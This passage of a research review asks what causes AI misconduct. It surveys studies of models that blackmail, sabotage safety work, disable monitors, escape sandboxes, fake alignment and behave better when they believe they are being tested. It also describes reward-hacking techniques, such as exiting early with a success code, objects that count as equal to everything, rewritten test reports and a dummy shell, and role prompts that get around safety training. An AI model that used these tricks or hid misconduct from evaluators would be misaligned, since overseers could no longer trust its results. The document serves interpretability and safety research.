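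*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds that coherent concepts appear only after an initial group of layers and are replaced near the end by preparation for the next word. Steering the model's middle layers, rather than its early or late ones, is therefore more likely to affect its belief that it is being tested.

The strength α is easiest to interpret if v is first rescaled to the average length of the activations at that layer. Then α = 0.2 means a push one-fifth as large as a typical activation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tries values from −1 to 1 at many layers. Donnelly and colleagues use smaller pushes, of 10% to 12%, at six layers at once. They chose these settings on separate prompts, which avoids circular analysis.

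Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt it, so the investigator also needs to steer with random vectors of the same length as v. These change the activation by the same amount but contain almost none of the concept, because in 5,000 dimensions a random vector's cosine similarity with v is typically only about 0.014. If v were no different from 19 random vectors, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time. But a larger effect than random vectors is fairly weak evidence, because a change that corresponds to nothing the model represents may have little effect. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, makes a stricter comparison.

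*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared v with random directions to check how well it predicts what models write. A prompt's position along v correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test (at most 0.19), and random directions predicted this at least as well for four of the six models. Steering toward the test side still increased such mentions, so a direction can control what a model says about tests even if it doesn't predict when the model will mention them. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B.

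### What steering does to behavior

Hua and colleagues tried steering on a model whose behavior was known to depend on whether it believed it was being evaluated. As Donnelly and colleagues describe the experiment, the model had learned to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. It treated any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering the model toward deployment reduced the type hints, so the method can weaken a behavior that depends on that belief.

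Steering worked less well on Donnelly and colleagues' own model. Steering with a direction from Hua and colleagues' work reduced the share of answers containing the § symbol from 5.0% to 0.2% on the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. The exam format may be too strong a sign of a test for steering of this strength to overcome.

Abdelnabi and Salem made steering permanent by editing the model's weights. They trained a classifier to recognize passages where a model voiced awareness of a test, and took the direction the classifier used. They then added a multiple of that direction to each of the 800 rows of the model's weights most closely aligned with it. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each model carried out.

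| Model | Institution | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distilled R1 | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distilled R1 | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

QwQ and the distilled model complied more when the edit made them more aware of being tested and less when it made them less aware. That fits a model that either wants to please the examiner or thinks the consequences are unreal. But in QwQ's unedited runs, those that voiced awareness had complied less. The two results come from different sets of tasks, but they show that it is risky to infer a cause from what a model mentions.

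Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the edit made it less aware of being tested, and the researchers infer that awareness had been restraining it. If so, making it more aware should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose slightly. Part of the first increase may therefore come from the edit damaging the model. The researchers also allowed edits up to five times stronger toward unawareness than toward awareness. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect is unrelated to test awareness.

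Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers steering in both honeypot scenarios and longer audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing representations related to being tested made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Lynch and colleagues cite a later experiment on the same model in which suppression raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

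In that experiment, evaluation awareness seems to have prevented blackmail, so something else must explain why the model blackmails without it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes blackmail by Claude models to behavior that they learned in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and that later training did not sufficiently suppress.

The size of the reported effect varies across newer Claude models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested increased misconduct, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Anthropic says in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices such awareness significantly more than its predecessors, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

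*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different kind of measurement in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

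This score is a judgment about causes, not an experimental result. The post criticizes the card for giving little or no information about how Mythos 5.2 would have behaved without awareness of being tested. If that is right, the 43% could include audits where the model behaved better than it would in real use, where it behaved worse, and where only some harmless choice changed.

Anthropic has sometimes decided that a model's awareness of being tested makes the test uninformative. It declined to publish full results for three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, according to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that the software developer Willison quotes. The model had voiced awareness of being tested in all three, and Anthropic expected that it recognized the tests even when it didn't say so.

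### What else a direction can carry

A direction that separates tests from real use will usually separate other things too. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic derived some of its directions for Sonnet 4.5 from pairs of sentences that introduced a scenario as fictional or real. It also used an internal feature related to AI safety. Suppressing such directions may make a model take a story more seriously, or think less about safety, whether or not it suspects a test.

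*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives direct evidence of this overlap. Its readout method estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say later. The words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in this readout when Sonnet 4.5 recognized an evaluation, and removing these representations could bring out concealed misconduct. But "fictional" also appeared when the model was playing a character. In another model, trained to cheat on coding tasks, the researchers counted "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" as signs of deceptive intent. Removing the representation of "fake" could therefore weaken a model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake, its thoughts about faking something, or both.

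A general loss of suspicion could also explain the result for Mythos Preview. A model that is less suspicious overall will cooperate more readily with a dishonest user, even if its beliefs about evaluation had no effect on its behavior. To check, investigators could build a second direction from pairs that differ in how suspicious the user seems but contain no hint of a test. If steering with that direction increased misuse just as much, the effect would not be specific to evaluation awareness.

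Strong steering can also stop a model from working properly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength. Less obvious damage is more misleading, because a confused agent may misbehave less when it can't carry out a plan, or more when it loses track of a rule. Investigators should test the steered model on ordinary tasks at the same strength and check whether the effect on misconduct already appears at low strengths.

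Steering may also suppress talk about tests without changing the model's belief that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues' model shows that one can change without the other. On MMLU, training halved the share of answers in which the model mentioned a test question, from 34.5% to 17.0%, yet it still marked nearly every answer with the symbol. Abdelnabi and Salem's edits eliminated voiced evaluation awareness on HarmBench in all three models. But they had found their direction in passages where the models voiced awareness, so the direction may mainly control whether models voice it.

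Reading the activations does not yet solve this problem. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from activations with three families of methods. They measured how often each ranked a case with the symbol above one without it, where 50% is chance. The best typically scored about 72%, while directions built from contrasting prompts scored only 45% to 56%.

A steered model might also notice the steering. It would then have good reason to think it was in an experiment, which is the belief the investigator is trying to remove. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect when someone had added a direction to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions with no false alarms and named the added concept 71.2% of the time. These models had special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can do this. Detecting the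 steering did not help the models resist it, and the trained models were easier to steer.

### Did the belief operate in the original run?

If strengthening a model's belief that it is being tested increases misconduct, the belief can cause misconduct, but it may have been absent from the run under investigation. Removing the belief is more informative because doing so can change only behavior that depended on it. For QwQ and real institutions, making the model more aware that it was being tested raised compliance by 20.1 percentage points, but making it less aware lowered compliance by only 7.4 points, from 36.2% to 28.8%. If the second edit removed all awareness and did nothing else, awareness accounts for about a fifth of the model's original compliance. Relying on the 20.1-point increase alone would greatly overestimate its role.

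To explain a particular run, an investigator could resample it from just before the misconduct, suppressing evaluation awareness in some continuations and a random direction in the model's activations in others. If awareness helped cause the misconduct, suppressing only awareness should make it less common, while suppressing the random direction should not. The restart point should come before the model writes down a plan, because the model could otherwise follow the plan even with the belief suppressed.

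Only Google can do this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because outsiders have no access to the model's activations. Outsiders can still edit the sabotage scenario, for instance by replacing the convenient flaw in the training pipeline with one from a real codebase. They can then run each version several hundred times to see whether sabotage becomes less common.

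## Had the model's character changed during the run?

Even a model that believes its surroundings are real may misbehave because of persona drift. The term covers three events: a model may move away from its usual character gradually over a long conversation, it may switch suddenly because the prompt assigns it a role, or further training may have changed its character before the run began. If only one of these had happened, an investigator would expect to see the following.

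| What happened | In the transcript | In the activations | In a fresh context with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Tone and self-description shift over many turns | A measure of character moves over many turns | The usual character returns |
| A role in the prompt | The model speaks in the role from its first reply | The measure jumps as soon as the role appears | The change persists if the prompt still contains the role |
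| Further training | Strange or harmful answers even to short, unrelated prompts | The measure differs from the original model's on the same prompts | The change persists |

### Measuring character

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as malice or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that finding one requires only a plain-language description of the trait. Investigators turn the description into contrasting instructions, for example to be evil or to be kind, and the model answers questions under both. As with the direction for evaluation awareness, they then subtract one average from the other, in this case the average activations under the kind instructions from those under the evil ones, to get the persona vector v.

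To follow a run, investigators average the activations over each turn t and project the result onto v:

score(t) = h̄(t) · v / |v|.

A rising score means that the activations increasingly resemble those that the instruction to be evil produced.

Evil and kind answers also contain different words, so part of v may reflect what the model said rather than the character it was playing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by having the model read the same answer under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answer is identical, the difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker.

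A persona vector measures one trait, so it can miss a change in another. *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model is from its usual character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with 1,200 answers per role. For each model, they averaged the activations for every role it fully adopted, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activations when it answered as itself. The difference gives the axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near its assistant end, and others such as ghost and bard lie near the opposite end.

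The axis does not show what kind of character has replaced the assistant. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing the angel.

### Drift in conversation

Gemma, Llama and Qwen all drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Other AI models played the users, and the conversations lasted up to 15 turns. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So "drift" may be a misleading word for much of this. A model that sounds unlike itself on turn 15 may mostly be responding to the latest user message, though that message also depends on the earlier conversation.

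One conversation shows how an assigned role differs from gradual drift. The first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen was far from the assistant end of the axis from the start. Ordinary requests for explanations later moved it back toward that end. Until then Qwen had consistently supplied unethical information, but afterward it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the continuations.

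To test whether distance from the usual character leads to harm, the researchers assigned Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Qwen gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

They then held activations within their normal range, a method they call activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes the activations all the time, whereas capping acts only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ. It replaces h with

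h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0),

where v̂ is the axis rescaled to length 1. If τ is 10 and the projection is 4, this adds 6 units of the assistant direction. If the projection is 13, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical value and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The harmful requests came with a role designed to get around safety training, a trick that had worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly by their effect on these same prompts, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones.

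This figure covers roles that a prompt imposes. The evidence that capping also stops harm from gradual drift comes from a few conversations. In one, Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested that the user seek support from other people.

### When training changes the character

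The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss began with Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The measured rate depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

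In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They then selected the 1,000 features that had grown most and steered the model with each. Ten had the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them.

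Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, which suggests the training may teach a model to give bad advice as a satirist would. Some reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for wrong answers named a new character in their chain of thought, such as a "bad boy persona". The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. That fits a shift toward a character the model already knew from text, and would be surprising if the model had acquired a whole new set of values.

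Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

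Nadaf extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then removed them from the model's activations throughout that training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior the training was meant to teach. Removing the persona directions may therefore have stopped the model from learning that behavior at all, not only from extending it to other subjects.

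Other results from 2026 challenge the idea that harmful training switches a model to one evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model misbehaved more on prompts whose activations, before the training, were closer to those of the training examples. The average correlation between this distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Rewriting the same training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. If the training had simply made the model evil, the subject of the prompt and the format of the training material should not matter so much.

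Li and colleagues also compared these models with ones prompted to be evil. On average, the prompted models showed almost no relationship between distance and harm, but results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after harmful training, so this measure did not distinguish the two kinds of change.

A direction extracted from one model does not always work in another. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction extracted from that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing one extracted from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. An investigator who uses a direction from a differently trained model could therefore make the misconduct worse and wrongly rule out a change of character.

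Asking a model about its character is also unreliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad material. All six gave many harmful answers. The models were then asked whether a description of a good or a bad AI fitted them better. The three trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the bad one at least 96% of the time, but the three trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the good one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. The persona features are probably a real cause, but different training seems to produce different mixtures of them.

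### Evidence from agents

Most of this evidence comes from chat, and far less comes from agents using tools. *The Assistant Axis* studied conversations with models that did no separate reasoning, and the experiments on emergent misalignment mostly scored single answers to questions.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest source, collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work, from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy. A second model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The researchers compared this score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

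In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. The drop often came early instead of building up steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 lower after a single step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had barely changed at step 5 but had dropped by the same amount by step 25. Most of the 23 models were reading a transcript written by a Claude model, so they may have been copying its tone. Newer models still differ widely. In a September 2026 extension, the drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

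These scores measure tone, and a model that says it likes Python has not misbehaved. The average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and five judge models disagreed about whether there was a drop at all. Real coding sessions can change how a model talks about itself, but that is little evidence that they lead it to sabotage anything.

Activations are also harder to interpret in agents, where a stronger internal signal of reward hacking does not necessarily mean more misconduct. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tested models in a text-based household game with flaws they could exploit. A version of Qwen trained only on cheating examples had a stronger signal than one trained on a mixture of cheating and honest examples, but it exploited the flaws much less.

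### Testing a misbehaving agent

Suppose the coding agent that disabled its monitor had already worked for several hours. An investigator with access to the agent's activations can begin by plotting its position on the assistant axis at every turn. If drift led to the sabotage, the position should shift before the agent first considers disabling the monitor. A shift that starts only when the agent writes its plan could be a result of the plan.

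The investigator also needs the same plot for honest runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that an agent's activations move in a common direction as it approaches a tool call, whether or not it is cheating. The researchers had to separate out this shared movement to find the part that depended on whether the agent was cheating. Without honest runs for comparison, an investigator could mistake the movement that precedes any tool call for a change of character.

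Next, the investigator can restart the run many times from a point before the plan and cap the activations at their usual level. If sabotage becomes much rarer, and capping along a random direction has no such effect, drift probably contributed. The capped agent must still be able to do its job. In the reward-hacking experiments, steering a model away from cheating also made it more likely to stop and submit a failing solution, so misconduct could disappear only because the agent quit early.

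Continued sabotage is weaker evidence against drift, because steering may restore the measurement without restoring the character. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis, its activations recovered but its answers sounded slightly less like the assistant's. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a partial recovery in a misaligned Llama 3.3 70B. Steering the model toward honesty raised its honesty score above the original model's, but misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

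The investigator can also restart the agent with a short context. If the fresh copy disables the monitor just as often, gradual drift is an unlikely cause. The summary of the facts should come from the files, not the agent, because the agent's own summary might carry the changed character into the new context. Coding tools routinely compress long sessions into summaries, and Ding and colleagues found that this hardly changed the drift across 169 such events.

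If the fresh copy leaves the monitor alone, something in the history affected the agent's behavior. The agent's character may have changed, or it may have lost track of its instructions.

### Drift or forgotten instructions?

As a model writes each token, it gives different weights to different parts of the earlier text, a process called attention. The opening instructions can receive a smaller share of the weight as the conversation grows. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier researchers who called this attention decay and used it to explain why models abandon an assigned persona within a few turns. On this account, the agent has the same character as before, but the rule against touching the monitor now influences it less.

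Replacing the history with filler of the same length can separate the two explanations. The agent should misbehave about as often after the filler if length alone weakens the instructions, and less often if the content of the history changed its character. In *ContextEcho*, real sessions changed the models' tone more than filler did, sometimes within a few steps, so length can't account for that change. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real ones, which suggests that the change came from coding work in general rather than any particular sequence of events.

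Another way to check is to ask a copy of the agent, taken just before the misconduct, what its instructions are. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from agents that use tools to trade stocks in a simulation. Most of the recent models kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps despite pressure to abandon it, but many drifted from it when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already done so.

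In a version where the goal changed partway through from reducing emissions to making a profit, most of the models that took over recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they often kept the old environmental stocks. They had not forgotten the goal, but a change of character is not the only other possible explanation for keeping the stocks. Menon and colleagues found that telling the models more explicitly to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, sometimes helped, most of all with GPT-5-mini. Some of the models may also have been continuing the pattern in the history.

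In a more direct comparison, Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange into coding sessions that reminded Claude Sonnet 5 it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected style of reply. Its average score for sounding like the assistant rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the improvement came from the interruption.

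The investigator could insert one of three messages just before the coding agent first plans to disable the monitor: the exact rule about the monitor, a reminder of the agent's usual character that does not mention the rule, or an unrelated note of the same length. If the agent had forgotten the rule, restating it should reduce the sabotage, and the character reminder should do no better than the unrelated note. If the agent's character had drifted, the character reminder should reduce the sabotage. Restating the rule might also reduce it in that case, because the rule gives even a drifted agent a new reason to comply, so comparing the character reminder with the unrelated note is more informative.

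## Was the behavior rewarded in training or copied from text?

If an agent disables its monitor just as often in a fresh context and in its usual character, it probably learned to do this in training. Two kinds of training could produce the same transcript. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded the agent for passing speed tests, regardless of what it switched off to pass them. Or the agent may be imitating text from pretraining, such as forum posts by programmers who turn off a slow logger before a deadline, or science fiction in which an AI stops its overseers from watching it.

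| Question | If a flawed reward is the origin | If text is the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conduct become more common during reinforcement learning? | Yes, once the model finds that it pays | Not necessarily, and it may fade |
| Does the model already do it before that stage? | Rarely | Yes, when the prompt resembles the right kind of text |
| What does the conduct follow? | What the grader rewards | The characters and the kind of story |
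| What removes it? | Repairing the reward and retraining | Removing the text and retraining |

No single row is decisive. Misconduct can rise during reinforcement learning because the model gets better at carrying out plans it already had, and a model fresh from pretraining may have a habit but not show it because it can't yet use tools.

### Training the model again

Investigators can test the last row with a training ablation. They train the model again without one ingredient, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models' behavior. Adding a suspected ingredient is usually easier, but it shows only that the ingredient can cause the conduct, not that it did. Strengthening a belief by steering has the same limitation.

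Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, takes far fewer resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some of its training tasks did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. The comparison shows that the habit began during reinforcement learning, but it can't show which tasks caused it.

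A third approach traces a behavior to particular training examples. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking before training starts, cites a method that follows the steps of training. Let g_t(x) be the direction in which the model's weights would have to move at step t to make the text x more likely, and let η_t be the size of the step. The estimated influence of a training example z on a piece of misconduct b is

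influence(z, b) = Σ η_t g_t(z) · g_t(b),

summed over the steps at which the model trained on z. A large positive score means that learning z also moved the weights toward b. This is an approximation, so investigators should still retrain without the highest-scoring examples to see whether the misconduct goes away.

### When only cheating can pass

To follow cheating through training, researchers need tasks where it can't be mistaken for honest work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the specification requires a function to return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The researchers instructed models to put the specification first, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on real software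 repairs, but only 2.9% of short puzzles altered in the same way.

These rates don't show whether the cheating was rewarded in training or copied from text. A model that earned reward for passing tests would cheat here, and so would one that imitates programmers who patch an inconvenient test. The rates also depend on the situation. GPT-5 cheated on 1% to 92% of another set of puzzles, depending on how the prompt described the job. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 hand a faulty task to a human, its cheating rate on a set of repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

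Researchers can learn more about where the behavior came from by running the benchmark before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Afterward, both models tried to cheat much more often on tasks they had not trained on, including ImpossibleBench, which shows that reward can produce the behavior.

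Real training offers plenty of opportunities for cheating to be rewarded. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. One public collection exposed the correct solution in its version history, and another included problems with no problem statement. If a model can't work out what to do without a statement, it can earn reward only by guessing or cheating, as on an impossible test. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

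### How far does cheating spread?

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also behaves worse in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team used coding environments from its own production training that allowed three cheats. A program could exit with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counted as equal to everything, or rewrite the test report. Models learned about the cheats from their prompts or from documents that the researchers added to earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for passing the tests.

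Once the models cheated, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims, although training had rewarded none of this. This broader misconduct resembles emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but here it began when the models learned to exploit their reward.

Anthropic later trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before this training took far less extreme actions in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic added flawed environments instead of removing them, so the experiment doesn't show how much such environments contributed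 to the behavior of its released models.

Outside Anthropic, the results are mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the 2025 study with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most conditions, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In one scenario, a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Two Olmo 7B models whose training differed only in the random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, while both rarely misbehaved on most other tests.

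Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. GPT-OSS learned to cheat in inventive ways, at one point replacing the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on nearly all of the misconduct tests from the Anthropic study. Both are capable of becoming broadly misaligned, since they do so after direct training on insecure code.

One difference is that Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover the cheats themselves, because no document or prompt described them. The researchers suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. They also consider that their tasks may have taught a varied set of tricks, or that training was too short. If the documents explain the different results, some of the spread that Anthropic attributed to reward also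 depended on text.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting separates the effect of rewarding cheating from the effect of how the prompt presents it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique for models that learn from examples. When they changed the training prompts to openly request the unwanted behavior, the models showed less of it after training.

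*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) quotes several prompts for reinforcement learning. The most permissive one says that cheating helps developers test their environments and asks the model to cheat whenever it can. A milder one says that the only goal is to make the grading script pass. Two others forbid the cheats, and one of them adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

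In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, with and without permission to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Those trained without permission also became more misaligned on other evaluations, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

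The reward was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The spread seems to depend on what kind of AI the model associates with its own cheating, and Llama must have had an association of this sort before this training began. Pretraining text is the most likely source. When Golechha and colleagues tried permissive prompts on Olmo 7B, they did not see the same benefit, and misconduct on two tests was highest with those prompts.

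Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126 (p = 0.008).

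Training on documents did work when the association was new to the model. Models first trained on documents linking reward hacking to certain ethical stances adopted those stances when they later learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add an association but do not easily replace an existing one. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change it.

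### Does the conduct follow the payoff or the story?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. One copy of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint read invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy of the same checkpoint read documents saying the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

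At an early checkpoint, the copy given documents saying that the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning, as we would expect if the model had learned to pursue reward. Both sets of documents mention honesty, which may make a model more honest in general, but comparing the two copies cancels most of that effect.

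The researchers also tested coding habits with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Familiar stories about AI give a model no reason to care about such habits. The o3 checkpoints still sided with the grader increasingly as training went on, while their response to other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little. These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The method also doesn't distinguish seeking reward for its own sake from trying to avoid correction.

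The opposite test changes the story but not what the agent gains by misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they renamed the AI, which made Sonnet 4 misbehave more often. Sabotage brought the same advantage under any name, so a motive to earn reward does not predict the difference.

### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. For two more, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in one model's training data and well in the other's. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how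 often it chose the misaligned one.

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The 45% and 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that either model had learned to behave like an evil AI. The effect of good examples is much clearer. It carried over to scenarios that the invented documents did not cover, and it persisted through later training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The bad examples had no such lasting effect, since the model trained on them ended up better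 than the one trained on ordinary text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini on some of the same invented documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Good and bad examples moved the model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions in the expected directions. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of document made no consistent difference, except on blackmail, where good examples led to better behavior.

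OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tests also differ. Choosing between two described actions is close to predicting how a story continues, whereas an agent has to find the opportunity for misconduct and act on it. The 9% figure therefore leaves much uncertainty about how strongly text about AI influences real agents.

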